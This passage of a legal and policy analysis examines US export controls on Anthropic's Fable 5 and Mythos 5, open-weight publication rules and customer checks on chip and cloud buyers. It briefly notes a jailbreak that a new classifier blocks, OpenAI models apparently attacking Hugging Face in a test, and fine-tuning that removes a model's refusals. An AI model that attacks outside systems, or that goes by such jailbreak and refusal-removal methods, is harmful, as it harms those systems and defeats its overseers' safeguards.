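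Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

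Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two week government ban* reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new classifiers.

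California and New York could not have demanded any of this under their disclosure laws, including the promise Commerce obtained about models that did not yet exist. The order also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

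### The two legal authorities

Lutnick cited one provision of the Act and one of the EAR. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It gives a letter informing one person of a licence requirement as an example, so Congress expected letters of this kind. But the power applies to technologies that several agencies have already identified together, after public notice and comment. The section also requires the agencies to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

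There is no public sign that the agencies did this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. That question is awkward for Commerce because a control on one company's model does little to limit a capability that its competitors also sell.

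The second authority, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), does not depend on that process. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that BIS had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this provision to require a licence for every foreign person. The order applied to a British engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco offices in the same way as to a Chinese intelligence officer.

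Commerce could reply that only a worldwide rule would have worked, because a Chinese officer can open an account from Toronto or disguise a computer's location, and Anthropic had no way to tell. This is a reasonable practical point, but it would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful, which is hard to reconcile with a provision written around a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd and adds that Lutnick never identified the military-intelligence use he had in mind.

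### Is a model "technology"?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports, which the Act defines as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Commerce therefore had to show that the models were items the Act controls and that letting someone use them counted as exporting them.

The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as a machine or software. Weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run the model without them. A model as a finished product that people use fits less well. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not specify which controlled items someone would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology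 has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word there has nothing to do with AI.

Commerce could avoid part of this problem by writing a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. BIS could describe in technical terms the models it is worried about, so other developers would know whether the rule covered them. BIS would still have to explain why using such a model is an export.

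### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

Fable 5's users receive only text, never the weights, source code or network design. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a foreign person who briefly sees an item has not necessarily received the technology inside it, and that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe an exchange of messages as a release of the model's technology.

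BIS had also taken the opposite position on cloud services for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as not being an export if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the software industry had relied on them widely. An advisory opinion does not bind BIS for ever, but an agency that reverses a settled reading without explaining why will struggle to defend the new one. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power, although courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law.

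The EAR's treatment of object code also counts against Commerce. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving them the same program as object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from the object code. A user of Fable 5 receives less than object code, because Anthropic does not hand over the program in any form.

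Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers so that it gains some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to Claude. If people in China can copy some of a model's abilities by prompting it, then access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review replies that sharing object code is not a controlled release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it, and that the same should hold for model access.

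That comparison is imperfect because, by Anthropic's own account, distillation already works well enough that foreign laboratories use it. But distillation takes a great many queries, so the argument would support limiting bulk use, or banning accounts that appear to be harvesting answers, much better than it would support banning a single question from a tourist in New York.

Another theory is that the model's individual answers are the export. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user the information needed to develop or use such a tool, the answer is arguably controlled technology. This theory avoids the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer.

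The output theory is stronger than the distillation theory, but it does not match Lutnick's order, which covered the two models rather than any category of answer. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to argue that it needed to ban all foreign use because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the controlled answers. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The theory also raises a First Amendment problem, because Commerce would be banning answers for the information in them.

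Commerce's claim to control model weights looks sound, and its claim to control some outputs is plausible. Its claim to control every use of a hosted model by every foreigner is weak.

### Legion LegalTech and the limits of judicial review

A weak legal argument may still be enough for BIS, because Congress made the agency's decisions hard to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to give public notice and take comments on new rules, and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from nearly all of this. A company therefore cannot ordinarily ask a judge to cancel a licence requirement because the evidence was weak, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

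A company can still challenge BIS on two grounds, by arguing that it violated the Constitution or that it acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it. The second argument is very difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued that the Act did not allow BIS to restrict its purchases over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered the claim but refused to suspend the restriction. It said that a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, so a plausible argument that the agency misread the law is not enough.

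Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company is American, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had built its platform on Anthropic's models and told the court that the harm from losing them was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it in the meantime.

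According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption was an obstacle to the last claim. To win the first, Legion would have had to show that answering a prompt is clearly outside the Export Control Reform Act's definition of an export. Much of the best evidence for this comes from BIS's own rules and opinions, not from a prohibition written by Congress, so the *Changji Esquel* test could have defeated a claim that many export lawyers would find convincing. A constitutional claim might have had a better chance, because the order had no published standards and no end date, two of the faults that judges found in the encryption rules.

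The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls, so Legion might have persuaded a judge that the dispute wasn't over, but by then its developers had regained access to the model. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, negotiated instead of suing. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government would have hurt the sale.

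The next company to receive such a letter will therefore face the same uncertainty about whether the order is lawful. It will have to comply at once or risk prosecution, and a judge may not consider that question for months.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not forbid Americans inside the United States to use Fable 5. It mentioned "in-country" transfers, but the EAR uses that term for a change of user or use inside a foreign country. Americans lost access because Anthropic did not know which of its users were American.

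Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply with the order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the order, notes that people could sign up with little more than an email address, that nobody asked for their nationality, and that a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location, easily defeats a geographical block. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston, whom a geographical block would have missed. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and faced a threat of prosecution, so its only safe choice was to shut everyone out.

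The institute's claim that compliance is "completely impossible" is true only of that Friday evening. Banks routinely check identity documents, and Mayer Brown attributes Anthropic's difficulty to short notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

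A developer that had verified its users in advance could instead respond to the same letter by keeping the model running for US citizens and permanent residents inside the country, moving everyone else to an older model that the order did not name, and applying for licences for its most important foreign customers. Business accounts would take more work, since an American company may employ people of dozens of nationalities, and the developer would need each employer to keep its foreign staff off the model. But the developer could still sell the model in the US, and it would have more time to argue with Commerce.

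This would make export controls more precise but less useful for stopping a dangerous model. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, an American criminal at home could have used it as easily as a Russian one abroad, and a more precise export order would not have cut off the American's access. A verified user could also pass answers to someone abroad. That would be illegal if an answer counted as controlled technology, but the developer might never find out. Commerce stopped all use of Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic lacked a system that many companies may now build.

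The precision would help foreign users, but only those Commerce approved. Commerce granted the 26 June exemption by organisation and restored access for approved organisations' foreign employees, so it did not in the end treat nationality as a good measure of risk. The blanket rule hurt defenders abroad. Axios reported that the shutdown had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and some European lawmakers took it as proof that the EU needed its own AI systems.

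Unlike the state laws, export controls can restrict a hosted model within hours and before harm occurs. But they depend on a doubtful reading of "release" and on the developer obeying without going to court. If the aim is to stop American users as well, they also depend on the developer not knowing who its users are.

### Models used only inside the developer

Commerce's legal position is stronger when a model has no customers, at least with respect to any engineers who handle its weights directly. Showing controlled weights to a foreign colleague is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "release" than letting that colleague prompt the model. An is-informed letter could therefore require a licence before any foreign employee worked with an unreleased model's weights, without relying on the theory about remote access. Copying the weights to a data centre abroad would plainly be an export.

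Such an order could easily do more harm than good. Rozenshtein warns that it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that over time it would make hiring foreign specialists much harder for American companies. Commerce seems to have noticed this problem, since the letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again. But the letter left the rules for Fable 5 unchanged, so for four more days those employees still needed a licence to use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

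BIS would also have to know that the model existed, because an is-informed letter must specify what it controls. Large developers send summaries of the risks of internal use to California, which has no duty to pass them to Commerce. A company could train and run an unannounced model for months before BIS had any reason to send a letter.

Even a well-informed BIS could restrict only the foreign employees. Export law does not restrict American staff from running a model on American servers, however dangerous the model is. If OpenAI had received such a letter before its models attacked Hugging Face, it could have assigned the test to US citizens and permanent residents and run it the same way.

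## Can export controls prevent the publication of model weights?

Publishing a model's weights gives foreigners the model itself, so Commerce would not need the strained reading of "release" that it relied on against Anthropic. But the EAR do not apply to published information or software. BIS can control a model's weights until the developer publishes them, but has little power over them afterwards.

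### What counts as published

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of the regulation), defines technology or software as published once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The rule also protects some earlier steps, such as sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign reviewer with the intention of publishing it. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so a developer does not have to decide which of the two its weights are.

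Under an older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), companies selling recorded software needed no licence if the public could buy it for no more than the cost of production and distribution. The current rule has no price limit.

The exclusion exists partly because requiring a licence to export a library book would achieve little when a foreign government can read the same copy in the library. It also lets scientists present their work without first asking officials for permission. Bernstein complained that the encryption rules required him to ask.

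A model that anyone can download and share counts as published. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's approval, but this restricts use more than sharing, so the weights probably still count as published. But if a developer gives its weights only to vetted laboratories and forbids them to share copies, the weights remain subject to the EAR.

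The law therefore gives BIS more power over a cautious, restricted release than over full publication. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* recommends limiting the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, to vetted researchers. A developer that followed this advice could need an export licence, but it could claim the exclusion if it posted the same weights for everybody.

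### Is the first upload an export?

Section 734.7 does not specify whether a developer needs a licence for the upload that makes its weights public. Suppose BIS requires a licence to export an unpublished model, and the developer posts the weights without one. BIS would argue that the upload sent the weights abroad while they were still subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that BIS has long considered making software available for download outside the United States to be an export. On this view, the developer broke the law by uploading the weights, even though they are free of control once published.

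The developer would reply that the regulation lists posting on the internet as a way to publish and does not require permission first. It would also argue that BIS would not have needed to write two exceptions to the exclusion, for encryption software and for gun files, if the first upload already needed a licence. BIS could answer that the exceptions also keep later copies under control.

The developer has the better argument, mainly because courts tend to resolve doubts about a criminal rule in favour of the accused. But few companies would risk prosecution to test that argument in court, and BIS could remove the doubt by amending its regulation.

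### Encryption code and gun files

The encryption exception places little burden on publishers. Published encryption software stays under the EAR by default, but the machine-readable program is exempt if its source code is also public and meets certain conditions. At most, these conditions require an email to BIS and the National Security Agency with the code's location. Developers do not have to wait for a reply before publishing, and since 2021 those whose code uses standard encryption methods have not had to send the email.

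The gun exception is much stricter, and came out of a long dispute. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department, which controlled such files at the time, told the group within days to take them down while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The department's rules excluded information in the public domain, much as the EAR exclude published information, but the department maintained that nobody could put controlled data into the public domain without its approval. BIS would make the same argument about a first upload of weights.

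Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016). The majority reasoned that waiting would harm the group only temporarily, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online forever, even if the government eventually won. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the restriction was probably an unconstitutional prior restraint.

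The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but a group of states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. In January 2020 the government transferred control of the files to Commerce, which added the current exception. It covers gun-making files posted online in a form that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The states also challenged the transfer, but the Ninth Circuit allowed it in 2021 because Congress had largely barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

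BIS could write a similar exception for weights. The gun rule depends on what a file does when someone loads it into a machine, so a book on gunsmithing remains uncontrolled. Weights also do nothing until someone loads them into a machine, and they are just as hard to recall as gun files. The gun cases give BIS a model for drafting and a good argument for keeping weights offline during a lawsuit, but they don't show that BIS would win, because neither appeals court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to license the files.

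### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written one list entry specifically for the weights of advanced AI models, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry was created by the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips and appeared five days before President Biden left office. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California later adopted the same threshold in SB 53.

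The entry excluded published weights, however capable the model. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold could therefore rise over time. For closed models built on published ones, a separate test was whether the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the computing used for the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

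BIS assumed that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. This is sensible as long as the computing power used in training is a good guide to capability. But the approach also allowed foreign developers to loosen American export controls. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies would not have needed a licence under this entry to export closed models trained with fewer operations.

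BIS said it left published weights uncontrolled because the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication currently outweighed the risks, which left room for a different decision later. Just Security's article on open-source models gives a more political reason, the backlash against California's SB 1047, which had covered open models. The exclusion had an odd effect, because a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Dubai could lawfully have posted them for the whole world.

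Sources disagree about whether the Diffusion Rule still exists because its status changed twice. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the announcement. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that companies might face questions about exports they had made since the announcement.

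That advice is now out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November and said that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed 4E091, although BIS kept some of the rule's chip provisions. The change is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

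### What BIS could do before a release

If an American developer announced that next week it would publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write a new list entry without 4E091's exclusion for published models and amend section 734.7 as it did for gun files. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the bureau make such changes without first asking for public comment.

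A court would have to accept that weights are "technology" under the Act, which is likely, and that the government may require a licence before publication, which is much less certain. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to defend than one based on the information the model contains, though computing power is a rougher measure of danger.

BIS could add the new entry without a vote in Congress, but Congress could cancel it. Under the Congressional Review Act, BIS would have to send the rule to both houses, which could nullify it by a joint resolution. Pillsbury notes that the resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and that it would stop BIS from issuing substantially the same rule again. Presidents would seldom sign a resolution cancelling their own administration's rule, so this check matters most when a new president takes office.

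BIS could act faster by putting the model in 0Y521, the holding category that Mayer Brown suggested for hosted models. The category covers unlisted items that BIS, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, thinks should be controlled for their military or intelligence value or for foreign policy reasons. A listing lasts one year unless BIS extends it. BIS has used the category for AI before, in January 2020, when it listed software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and required a licence for every destination except Canada. But a 0Y521 listing does not change section 734.7. BIS would have to either amend that section too or persuade a court that the first upload is an export that needs a licence.

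Congress barred Commerce from using the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited in June against the "informational materials", such as publications and films, that IEEPA protects from sanctions. To uphold controls on weights under that provision, a court would have to decide that weights are not informational materials, and it has little case law to guide it.

The quickest option is to send the developer an is-informed letter. The June letter's military-intelligence provision fits publication better than hosted access, because a Chinese intelligence officer could download the weights and run them without filters or monitoring. The developer could also comply by not uploading the weights, without cutting off its existing customers. But the provision applies only to items subject to the EAR, so the letter would depend on the same disputed reading of the first upload. A court would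 also have to accept an order that stops one company from publishing, with no published standard and no deadline for a decision.

Such a letter is the easiest of these measures to challenge under the First Amendment, and a constitutional claim is one of the few that Congress left open to exporters. The letter might still stay in force for a long time, because a judge who followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could refuse to suspend it while the case continued.

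All of these measures depend on BIS learning of the release in time. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, which may be the moment the weights go online. A developer that expected a letter could publish early without notice. Congress or BIS could close this gap by requiring a short notice, as the encryption rules do, but the notice would have to come some weeks before publication to be useful.

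### What controls can do after the upload

Once the weights are online, BIS could punish the developer if it had broken a licence requirement, and perhaps persuade it to delete the files. But as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. The Liberator gun files had spread within days. A frontier model's files are much larger, which slows copying a little, but far more people would have a commercial reason to keep them.

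In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control at this point but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because nobody can run a model without it. BIS's November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

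Export controls on chips apply whatever model the chips run, so they still work after a model's weights are published. They could make it harder for a Chinese company to serve an American open model to millions of customers, run thousands of copies as agents or train a successor. They would do little against a small group of hackers. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. The controls also don't reach an American criminal who runs the model at home, because nothing is exported.

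Some proposals go beyond export controls to a ban on open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Export law could achieve only a small part of such a ban. BIS could perhaps stop American developers from uploading weights, but an effective ban would also have to cover the platforms that host copies, the cloud companies that run them and the people who already have them. Much of that conduct takes place entirely inside the United States, so Congress would probably need to pass a new statute. Enforcing it would be difficult, because police would have to find files that fit on a portable drive.

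A ban on publishing weights could help or harm digital sovereignty. A foreign hospital that has already downloaded an American model can keep using it whatever the US government decides, which is one reason to prefer open weights to a hosted service like Fable 5. But the hospital would lose access to later versions under a ban, and might conclude that it should have chosen another country's model.

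*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that policymakers should stop treating models as simply open or closed, because a developer can publish some components and withhold others. A law could restrict only the weights of the most dangerous models while letting developers publish their training code and data. This would preserve some of the value of openness for researchers and reduce the First Amendment problem, since source code has a stronger claim to protection than weights.

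### Would restrictions move users to Chinese models?

Opponents of restrictions argue that people who cannot get an American open model will use a Chinese one. An August 2026 article in Just Security says that most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build a frontier model and will build on open ones. It concludes that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress but would shift adoption of open AI towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and do serious harm, and that it preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

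There is good evidence that users have alternatives to US open-weight models. Hedlin reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Stanford researchers found that 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

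These figures show that Chinese models would be ready substitutes if the supply of American open models stopped, but not how many users would switch to them because of a restriction. Chinese models became popular while American law didn't restrict open weights, so their success so far must have other causes, such as price, quality or American companies' decisions to keep their best models closed.

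The cyber estimate also gives a rough idea of what a restriction could achieve. Stopping an American developer from publishing a model weaker than the best Chinese open models would do almost nothing for safety. If the model matched the best closed ones, a restriction would delay open access to that level of capability by perhaps four to seven months, until a Chinese open model caught up, assuming that the gap stayed the same. Software companies could use the hosted version during those months to find and fix flaws in their products. The benefit would be temporary, and BIS would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

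American restrictions would be much more effective, and their benefit would last longer, if China also stopped its developers from publishing model weights. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese companies have so far kept publishing.

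### Foreign open-weight models

When a Chinese company publishes a model from China and an American downloads it, nothing leaves the United States, so there is no export for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to license. The Export Administration Regulations do cover certain foreign products made directly from specified American technology or software. BIS might try to extend this rule to models trained on American chips, but the published-information exclusion would still apply to the weights, and a licence requirement would have little effect on a company in China that had already uploaded them.

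BIS has more power over American companies that modify foreign models. If a company in Texas retrains a DeepSeek model to improve its hacking, the new weights are unpublished until the company uploads them. BIS could therefore send the company the same kind of letter it could send any other American developer. The original model would still be publicly available.

BIS can also restrict exports to the foreign developer. The Export Control Reform Act lets it list foreign persons who threaten national security and require licences for exports to them. Listing a company could deprive it of chips and slow its next model, but would not stop Americans from using the model it has already released.

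According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested in 2026 that they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Technology companies campaigned against the idea. According to the article, they were right that banning open models would be a mistake, but the models' developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. To keep the models out of the country, the officials would have needed restrictions other than export controls, such as import or sanctions powers, or a new statute. For example, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in early 2025 would ban imports of AI models from China, including open-source ones, and exports of AI models to China.

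## Can identity checks on chip buyers and cloud customers find dangerous development?

Even after a model's weights are public, running it for many users or training a better one takes large numbers of specialised chips. Developers must buy these chips or rent them from a cloud company. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires sellers to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report some customers to the government, much as banks do with account holders. US law imposes parts of such a rule on companies that export chips, but almost none of it on American companies that rent them out.

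### How conspicuous is a training run?

Customer checks can find dangerous development only if the developer looks different from other customers. Nvidia's H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or other chips, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is more realistic. At that speed, a training run at the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the California and New York acts takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

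Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, takes far less computing. For example, 10²² operations is a generous budget for removing a model's refusals. The costs below assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| | Frontier training run | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 6,900 |
| Example | 30,000 chips for 96 days | 64 chips for 4.5 days |
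| Cost | $139 million | $14,000 |
| Time on one eight-chip server | 990 years | 36 days |

A cloud company could hardly overlook the first customer, whose thirty thousand chips draw roughly 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Few data centres have that much spare power. The second customer's fine-tune uses as much computing in total as renting ten chips for a month, which many university laboratories and start-ups do. A reporting threshold low enough to catch it would produce more reports about ordinary customers than officials could review.

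The developer of the frontier model could split its order among ten cloud companies, but each would still have to supply 3,000 chips for the same 96 days, which is a large order. Spreading a training run over distant sites also slows it, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, although engineers are getting better at training this way. An agency could detect the split by collecting reports at a tenth of the threshold and adding them up, provided it could tell that the ten customers were the same developer.

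Resellers cause a similar problem. A cloud company that leases 30,000 chips to a reseller may never learn whether one developer or a thousand small businesses used them, so a rule has to make resellers pass on what they know about their customers. Someone fine-tuning a model doesn't need any of these tricks, because one rented server is enough.

### The five steps of a check

Suppose an unknown company asks to rent 30,000 chips from a cloud provider for three months. The provider first collects the company's name, address and means of payment and checks them against official documents. A newly registered shell company can pass this check without giving false information, because it does exist. The provider therefore also has to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company.

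The size of the workload is easier to establish, because the provider bills by the hour and can multiply the number of chips by the hours used and each chip's speed. The provider is less able to tell what the chips are doing, since 69 million chip-hours could be used to train one model or to answer questions from an existing model's users.

The provider then reports the customer to an agency and refuses or suspends service if the checks fail or the agency objects. The report is the most important step for AI safety because a cloud company has no special ability to judge whether a model will be dangerous and has a strong reason to keep a customer paying $139 million.

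As of December 2026, the law requires these steps very unevenly:

| Step | Exporter of advanced chips | US cloud company, foreign customer | US cloud company, American customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Sanctions screening only | Sanctions screening only |
| Beneficial owner | Yes, especially links to China | As far as sanctions require | As far as sanctions require |
| Workload size | Yes, if a data centre will serve Chinese companies | No | No |
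| Report | In licence applications and for some exempt sales | No general duty | No general duty |
| Refusal | Yes, without a required licence | Sanctioned persons, and known weapons or military-intelligence uses | Sanctioned persons |

### What chip exporters must find out

A sale of chips to an American company inside the United States is not an export, so the seller needs no licence unless it knows that the buyer will send the chips abroad illegally. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding the facts.

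Exporters also have to check where a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are. Since November 2023, they have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with either one in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, apparently because some exporters thought it had lapsed along with enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule.

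BIS published warning signs for chip sellers on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that pause. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarises the day's announcements. The signs include a buyer that never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them, and an address that does not fit the buyer's business. Under the guidance, sellers should also check whether the data centre has enough power and cooling to run the chips. The guidance creates no new licence requirement, but a seller that ignored an obvious warning would find it hard to deny knowledge later.

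In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. These licences require the Chinese buyer to perform its own KYC checks. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that a buyer offering cloud services needs BIS's permission to release model weights trained on the chips to any user not listed in the licence. Read literally, this condition could stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it had trained on such a cloud. BIS would struggle to enforce the buyer's promises inside China.

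### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until recently a Chinese company could lawfully rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. The investor Stephen Wu explained in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." In the summer a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping such rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

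BIS had long treated cloud services as outside the EAR, so its November rule controls the hardware instead, by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule measures computing power by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so it takes fewer of the faster chips to reach the threshold.

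A Chinese developer renting slightly fewer chips than that could finish the 10²² fine-tune in about nine hours but would need more than ten years for the 10²⁶ run. The rule is therefore well designed to catch frontier training but does nothing about fine-tuning.

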